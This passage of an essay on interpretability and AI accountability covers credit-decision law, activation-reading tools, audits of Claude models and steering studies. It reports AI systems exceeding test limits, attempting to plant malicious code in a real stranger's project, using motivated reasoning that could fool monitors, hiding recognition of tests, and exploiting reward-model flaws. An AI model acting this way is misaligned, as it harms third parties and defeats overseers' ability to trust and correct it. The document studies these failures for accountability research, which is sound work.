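In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, issued guidance saying that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The agency also warned that attribution methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

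The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the companies that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. Neither article requires anyone to identify a circuit or a feature. However, overseers should take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available" under Article 14,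 so better tools could raise the standard over time.

Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The article covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, whereas the Austrian ruling concerned automated ones. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

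As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to credit. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Even then, they will cover systems already in use only if the design changes significantly or they are meant for use by public authorities. Article 86 was not postponed, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

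### Is opacity a legal blocker?

Amodei describes the inability to see inside models as "literally a legal blocker" to their use in mortgage assessments. He names no statute, and he has a commercial interest, since he writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into an advantage in industries that value explanations of decisions. The rules support a weaker claim. Lenders may not rely on a model if they cannot give true reasons for a refusal, but they may use any method that finds those reasons. For a network that reads thirty entries on a form, changing one or two entries at a time will often be enough to find them.

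Amodei's claim is more plausible for a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and correspondence. These contain thousands of words, and the bank would not know which ones to vary. It could ask the model for its reasons, but the answer might be plausible but false. Suppose the model refused an applicant because it mistook her weekly payments to Casino, a French supermarket chain, for gambling. An internal feature for gambling, active on those lines of the statement, would point to the mistake. The bank could then confirm it with an ordinary black-box test, by replacing the shop's name and running the model again.

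The law therefore supports the premise that people must know the reasons for a decision, but not that they must know the mechanism that produced it. How much mechanistic interpretability adds depends on how often black-box tests fail to find those reasons, and they probably fail more often for language models than for credit scorecards.

### Four objections

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would say the bank should not use its network at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She adds that when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or income, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and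 number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Rudin seems to be right about the mortgage form. A bank that can get the same accuracy from a scorecard has little excuse for using a network, and a regulator could reasonably require it to prove that the network does better. The argument is weaker for tasks that no simple model can do, such as reading correspondence, where the alternative to an opaque model is a human reader. Mechanistic explanations also differ from the ones Rudin attacks, because they describe parts of the model itself and researchers can test them by intervening on those parts. They can still be wrong, as the rival circuits for a single behaviour show.

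A different objection comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London concludes that careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, and doctors who trusted them over trials have harmed patients.

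London's argument fits the risk officer well, because she wants to know how often the model is right. It fits the applicant less well, because a trial measures a treatment's average effect, while she is contesting a single decision by a lender whose interests may conflict with hers. A deceptive model, unlike a drug, might also behave differently because it is being tested, and then good test results would not show how it behaves elsewhere. London's argument is stronger for systems that are less likely to do this.

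In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that explanations help even with a single decision. Their example is a saliency map of an X-ray, which may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model found a sign of pneumonia there or something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for, so the map makes a wrong diagnosis look as reasonable as a right one. The paper recommends thorough validation instead.

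The criticism is justified, because saliency maps can look convincing even on a network with random weights. A feature is more informative than a highlighted region because it specifies what the model responded to. In the supermarket case, anyone who knows the chain can see from the gambling feature that the refusal rested on a mistake. But this works only when the reason is recognisably bad. If the model correctly weighs the applicant's debts and she would nonetheless have repaid the loan, inspecting the network will not reveal the error. Validation is needed to find out how often good reasons lead to wrong predictions.

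The last objection is that we hold human decision-makers, such as loan officers, accountable without examining their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people who demand to see an algorithm's inner workings hold it to a higher standard than human decision-makers. We accept it when humans explain their decisions by citing beliefs and reasons, although these explanations are often incomplete and sometimes made up after the fact.

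This criticism mostly fails against the law, because the Austrian ruling and Regulation B require reasons for a decision, not an account of the mechanism that produced it. It is a fair criticism of the case for interpretability, up to a point. However, a forum has ways of dealing with a loan officer that it lacks with a model. It can cross-examine her, she has a job to lose, and other people can guess at her motives because they have similar ones. Her prejudices also affect only the applicants she meets, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake at every bank that uses it. These differences may justify a higher standard for the model, particularly since researchers can inspect it without hurting anyone.

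### Who could use the explanation?

A faithful explanation is of little use to a forum that cannot question it. A bank that rents a language model from its developer normally sees only inputs and outputs. Article 86 gives the applicant a right against the bank, which depends on whatever instructions the developer supplies. If the developer alone holds the weights and employs the people who can study them, it can tell the forum what it found, but the forum cannot check this, so the stage that Bovens calls questioning hardly takes place. The same problem affects developers' published investigations of their own models.

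The law gives courts and regulators some access to information that companies keep secret. In the Austrian case, the EU judges held that a company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to a court or a supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, an authority that protects fundamental rights can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough to determine whether someone broke the law. For general-purpose models, such as large language models, Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The wording does not mention weights, but it seems broad enough to include them. Companies that refuse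 access risk fines.

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to design models for inspection. They propose networks made of separable modules with few active parts, and *audit hooks*, which would keep an unalterable log linking each decision to the circuits that produced it. An outside auditor could use the log to trace a decision or check whether a circuit behaves the same way across demographic groups. Certifiers would repeat a standard set of interventions on every new version, insurers would base premiums on how robust the safety-critical circuits were, and buyers would require traceability in their contracts. Access would depend on a person's role, so an auditor might see parts of a model that the public could not.

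Unlike explanations alone, the scheme provides consequences in Bovens's sense, such as a lost certificate, a higher premium or a cancelled contract. An insurer also has a reason to distrust a flattering account, because its own money is at risk. But *Interpretability as Alignment* is a proposal, and it acknowledges that the tools and institutions do not exist at the necessary scale and that the design constraints may make a model less capable. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a compelling but untrue story satisfies an audit. An unalterable log does not prevent this, because if several circuits explain a decision equally well and the hook records only one, the log will preserve an arbitrary choice. Expertise could also remain concentrated in a few rich organisations, in which case auditors would rely on the judgement of the companies they audit.

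For now, Amodei opposes a legal duty to examine models' internals, because he thinks the methods are too immature for anyone to know what such a law should require. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would provide transparency, but a forum would still have to question the companies.

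Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a mechanistic explanation. When the developer of a high-risk system learns that the system poses a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This duty begins in December 2027 for credit and similar uses. It falls on the developer, which has the model's weights. Reporting that "the model does this on one input in a thousand" would describe the failure without giving its cause.

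## Finding out why an AI system misbehaved

A developer investigating its own system can start with the system's written output. Many current models write out their working in a *chain of thought* before they answer, and an investigator can also ask a model afterwards why it acted as it did. The accountability argument for interpretability depends on the premise that these accounts can omit causes that examining the model's internals would reveal.

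### What a model's own account omits

A model's chain of thought comes from the same network whose behaviour is in question, and it may not include everything that affected the answer. An explanation the model gives afterwards is also an output of that network, so it may be incomplete too.

A small example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491, asked it to use a tool that runs code, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's activations suggested it had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool, and later relied on that answer. An attribution graph,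 which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91, active on the original question, outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's result. From the transcript alone, the model's behavior could look like deliberate concealment.

The graph does not settle whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy, so that part of the explanation is less certain. The researchers think the model did not mean to, because signs of deception appeared in the activations only as it gave the answer.

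In another test, the user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions at the top of the conversation mentioned a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the reward, it always gave an odd one. The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A black-box comparison was enough to find the cause because the researchers had planted the reward and knew which line to remove, whereas investigators of a real incident have to work out what to vary.

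### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder*, a tool Anthropic published in May 2026, made the activations in these cases readable. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text. Its two modules are both made from copies of the model under study.

1. Researchers record one activation from the model.
2. The *verbalizer* receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
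3. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a list of numbers.
4. The training procedure compares this list with the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close match.

The standard score for how well a reconstruction matches the original activation compares its squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (4, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Their average is (2, 2, 2), and guessing it gives a squared error of 4 each time. If the reconstructor produces (3, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2), its squared error is 1 each time, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and the autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

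Even a perfect score would not prove that the descriptions are true. The verbalizer could write "apple" for the first activation and "pear" for the second, although neither activation has anything to do with fruit. If the reconstructor learned to turn "apple" into (4, 2, 2) and "pear" into (0, 2, 2), the score would be 1. This could happen because training rewards the two modules for reproducing the numbers, and a private code can do that as well as an accurate description.

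To discourage such codes, the researchers first trained both modules on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

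The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer might name a historical work that the passage never mentions. The wrong title still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the mistake may barely affect the reconstruction. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

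These error rates cover only claims that anyone can check by reading the passage. A claim that the model suspects a trick has no comparable check. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A probe is less able to introduce such errors because it only multiplies and adds.

Researchers can test some descriptions by intervening on the model. In the odd-number experiment, they took a description in which even numbers were rewarded and changed "reward" to "penalty". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered in a random direction. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the answer.

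Even an unreliable description can help investigators decide where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in its original language. Anyone with access to the training data could check this evidence.

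### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may behave well only when it recognises a test, so the researchers auditing Opus 4.6 looked for cases where it recognised one without saying so. They used 16 evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. From each response they picked 50 words or word fragments at random and generated a description at each. They marked the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

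By this measure, the model recognised more than 5% of cases as tests in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. Written mentions exceeded 5% of cases in only one evaluation, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer.

The 5% threshold is a weak point. Taking 50 descriptions from each response gives 50 chances of a false alarm, the same problem as in the dead salmon study. If only one description in a thousand were wrong, about 5% of responses would still be marked. To allow for this, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for programming, and it marked two, or 4%. But with so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation that barely exceeds 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Some descriptions also only named a well-known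 programming benchmark, which is less worrying than a sign that the model suspects someone is testing its honesty.

Better evidence came from changing how much each situation resembled a test. When the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, the measured rate rose in all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences may have been noise. The measure therefore seems to track recognition, but a rate of 20% does not mean the model thought a test 20% likely. The measure can also miss recognition that the model states in writing. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less recognition than appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because the 50 sampled positions seldom fell near the sentence where the model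 mentioned a test.

In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with recognising that the model was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on those features. But as with any steering, the suppressed features may also have carried other information.

### An audit with a known answer

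It is hard to test whether these tools find the true cause of misbehaviour in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what that cause is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating the cause themselves. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed would score highly with a *reward model*, the automatic grader used in training. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 flaws in such graders, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

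Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not discover it.

The winning teams in the game had both the model's weights and its training data, and the losers had neither. Some winners used sparse autoencoders, and the game is often cited as a success for interpretability. But a team could also find the invented documents by searching the data for "reward model", without looking at any activations. The game therefore supports giving auditors more access, though it does not show which kind mattered.

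To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that linked it to known flaws in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea connecting it to the model's other habits.

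The agents had some help that a real auditor would lack, because the activations came from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for the graders' flaws. With activations from a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual flaws but not their common cause. The autoencoder also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. Agents did well without the autoencoder when they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. Looking inside the model was most useful when the data were unavailable, as they are to most people outside the company that trained a model.

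### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* traced them to AI agents in a cybersecurity test. The most serious conduct came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had been told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and some of its safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The institute found that this caused no real-world harm.

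During that run, Mythos 5 described the project's maintainer as a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. The obvious explanation is that the model mistakenly believed this. If so, good evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have made the model stop.

In the institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the scenario. During a long task, the software running a model periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated. They also added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue, with another program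 simulating the internet, and in others they stopped to ask it about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack, or preparations for one, in all 25 replays. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it usually stopped, but it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

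These results are strong evidence that the model was not making an honest mistake that better information would have corrected. They also show that the model's answers were a poor guide to what it would do. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people, but when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

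Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued in a circle that the maintainer could not be a real stranger because a proper test would never require an attack on one. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than weaker Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

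All of these conclusions came from replays, written reasoning and answers to questions, not from activations. Anthropic's inquiry also used replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Replays were a good way to find out which information changed the model's behaviour, because the investigators controlled what it saw.

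They were less suited to finding out what the model represented while it attacked. Its activations may have represented the maintainer as a real person and it attacked anyway, or it may have used the evidence only when someone asked. A question can prompt a model to combine clues for the first time, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to study activations from the original run. The remedy might differ, because in the first case the model would need to give more weight to harm, and in the second it would need to check for harm before acting. A probe or a natural language autoencoder could provide evidence about which case occurred, but the autoencoder generates about 500 words or word fragments for each activation. This makes it impractical for more than about ten thousand positions, and a long agent run can contain a million, so investigators would have to choose a few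 passages.

Studying internals could also help show whether better training explains why newer models behave better, a question that the replays left open. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, whereas the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to credit the improvement to better training, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. Researchers could repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the later models. If suppressing the features for recognising tests made these models attack, but suppressing random directions did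 not, that would be evidence that better training isn't the whole explanation.

Such false reasoning can also mislead the automated monitors that companies use to check models' transcripts for signs of misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident in the company's own tests, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic says its systems would have flagged the institute's incident at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Monitors that read activations would not have to rely on the model's stated reasoning, but they could lose this advantage if developers trained models to make the readings look harmless. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this concern about natural language autoencoders.

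### Who investigates the investigators?

A company's published inquiry into its own model counts as accountability in Bovens's sense only if an outside forum can question the company. Anthropic decides which experiments to run on its models and which results to release. It may do this honestly and well, and its report on the July incident was unflattering, but readers cannot tell what it chose not to examine.

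The institute's parallel inquiry partly solved this. Its investigators could read the models' full chains of thought, and a few could use unredacted transcripts. But they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so they could not test their main hypothesis about why it reasoned as it did. The two organisations also discussed their findings as they worked, which probably improved both reports but made them less independent.

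The institute was not a disinterested judge either, since it had designed the test and deliberately switched on internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. A full account of the July incident therefore has to cover the institute's conduct as well as the model's. The institute has since strengthened its monitoring and is sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for independent review.

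METR had already affected an inquiry into four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Before METR had judged anything, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with it when they noticed a set that the search had missed, and they found the fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

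METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets it interview employees, who may share confidential information. Evaluators who work inside a company on these terms can ask about things the company did not think to investigate, or preferred not to. But to check a claim about a model's internals, they would also need to run the model, record its activations and apply their own tools. Otherwise they would have to trust the developer's choice of layer, words and examples, each of which affected the results for Opus 4.6 or the planted objective.

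These arrangements also depend on the company's consent. METR's agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must agree to any extension. The institute also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The institute included the model in its October investigation, when it was already in use.

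## Correcting a model's decisions by acting on its internals

An investigator who finds out why a model fails still has to stop it from failing again. The argument for accountability assumes that people can do this by acting on what they find inside the model. That assumption combines three claims that need different evidence. Suppose a patient writes that her face has swollen since she started a new tablet, and a model is about to reply that she has nothing to worry about. The first claim is that the model *contains* the information that this is an emergency. The second is that someone who reads its activations can *detect* that it is about to give the wrong reply. The third, which control requires, is that someone can *correct* the reply by changing the activations so that the model tells her to call an ambulance but still reassures patients who are fine.

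### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested all three claims on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two language models 400 short cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. One model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model. The other was Steerling-8B, which is designed to run part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling detected 51 (35%).

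Qwen's activations seemed to contain much more information about hazards than its replies did. A probe trained on the physicians' labels reached an AUROC of 0.982. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Detecting the model's errors was harder. A direction from the hazards Qwen missed to those it detected separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814.

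Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of getting the models to detect hazards they had missed. In Steerling, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard to various fixed levels. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level for detected hazards. The other two methods added the direction from missed to detected hazards at one of Qwen's later layers. They call one of these activation patching, but both are steering in the sense used here. The table shows the best result for each method alongside random controls.

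| Intervention | Misses fixed | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

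The Steerling result looks like an effect of disturbing the model in general, since switching hazard concepts off should not help a model notice hazards, and random concepts did about as well. Steering with sparse autoencoder features changed no outcomes. The best method raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of 144, or 56%, but left 60 of the 79 original misses uncorrected. The direction itself probably mattered, because a random direction at half that strength did more harm than good, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing one at full strength.

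### Weak points in the triage study

About half of the 79 misses were adequate replies that the scoring program did not recognize. Qwen often advised staff to "contact the patient's healthcare provider", while the program searched for "call your doctor". When Basu and colleagues improved the program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. They argue that the scoring errors do not bias the steering results, because the same program scored replies with and without steering. However, they also used the program to decide which cases counted as missed when they calculated the steering direction. The direction may therefore partly represent a way of phrasing advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

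The probe's score has a different problem because the hazards and benign cases came mostly from different sources. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were vignettes that a physician wrote for the study and only 12 were real patient messages. Of the 256 benign cases, 68 were vignettes and 188 were real messages. A classifier could ignore the medical content and give every vignette a 1 and every real message a 0. A random hazard is a vignette with probability 132/144 = 0.917, and a random benign case is a real message with probability 188/256 = 0.734, so the classifier would score the hazard higher in 0.917 × 0.734 = 0.673 of pairs. In another 0.305 of pairs, both cases come from the same source and tie, which counts as half. The classifier's AUROC would be 0.673 + 0.152, or about 0.83.

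The probe scored well above 0.83, so it must have detected more than the source. But its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done very little computation. As with probes on random networks, most of the information may be in the words rather than in anything the model worked out. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text would show how much the model adds.

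Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions. The two figures measure different things, so accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's replies, as the original program read them, were right in 281 of 400 cases, or 70%. The probe had learned from hundreds of the physicians' judgements, whereas Qwen had only a short instruction, so some of the remaining gap may reflect different standards for what needs urgent action.

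The sparse autoencoder was too poor for its results to be much evidence about the method. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, while *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs on tens of billions. Basu's autoencoder also used an average of 1,455 features at a time, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they never showed that the same code could alter any behaviour, so the change may have been too weak.

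The study also counts the effects of steering only for hazard cases. A model that labelled every message an emergency would correct every missed hazard without losing any correct detections, so the number of new false alarms among the benign cases matters as much as the 19 corrections.

A better-controlled study still found that steering did not help. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined medical exam questions that a Llama model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe recognised these failures with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common class would have given 66.7%. Liu tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. The interventions were strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely.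 The same code worked when Liu used it to steer refusals.

### When the form of the question causes the error

Some triage errors depend on how the model has to answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models two versions of 60 cases, with the same medical text in both. In one version, the model had to choose a letter from A to D, with options ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, and in the other it answered freely. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was right in 55.0% of cases with letters and 71.7% in free text. The other two models did 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points worse in free text, though the 6.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

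A probe trained on activations from the medical text identified emergencies with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 in every model and both formats. Just before the answer, the AUROC fell to 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B and to chance in a Qwen model. When the models chose a letter, features for medical content were also inactive, and features for the answer instructions were active instead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer more than it affects the reading itself. The weaker signal before the answer is not enough to prove this, because the signal weakened about as much just before the free-text answers.

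Reordering the answer options improved the smallest model's accuracy but did not help the two larger models. The smallest model tended to choose B, a visit to a doctor in a few weeks, when the right answer was C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers reassigned the letters to the four options in every other possible order, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its level in free text. Changing the internal features or directions associated with the format altered at most 2 of the 60 answers. Reordering the options doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it makes sense to try it before steering.

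### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Acting on internals worked much better in a study of hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. The prompts included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and in simple tests these almost eliminated any difference in interview rates. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing one of them reversed the decision.

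To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race and one for gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of artificial examples. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. In the three-number network that sorts messages, this edit would change both the average complaint, (4, 2, 2), and the average praise, (2, 2, 1), to (3, 2, 1.5). Later layers would then receive the same values for both averages. The second number would stay at 2 because it doesn't differ between them.

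The researchers made this edit in four open models, at every layer and for every word or word fragment. The difference in interview rates was then typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the directions came from examples that signalled race in other ways. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Setting the projections to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma 3 models so much that they could not give valid answers.

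Hiring was easier to correct than triage in one important respect, because stopping a model from using race does not require knowing which applicants deserve an interview. Making the groups look alike is enough. A triage model has to rate some patients as more urgent but not others, so the right change depends on the patient. Equal interview rates do not show that the model chose the right applicants, so the hiring result supports only the narrower claim that people can stop a model from using a particular piece of information.

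### Why some features steer and others do not

A feature can affect a model's answer only through the later parts of the model that use it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. Two features for the colour green both activated when a model read a question about the colour of grass, and both seemed to favour words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

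The two features differed in their downstream connections. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other fed into features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Both features were about green, but the model used them for different tasks, much as versions A and B of the message-sorting network used the same activations differently.

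Goel and colleagues then tested whether downstream connections could predict which features would steer a model's answers. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given question, and asked a Claude model to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 meant that Claude always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, which are the usual basis for labels, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature directly promoted improved it further to 0.355. Ten groups are too few to say precisely how much the connections help.

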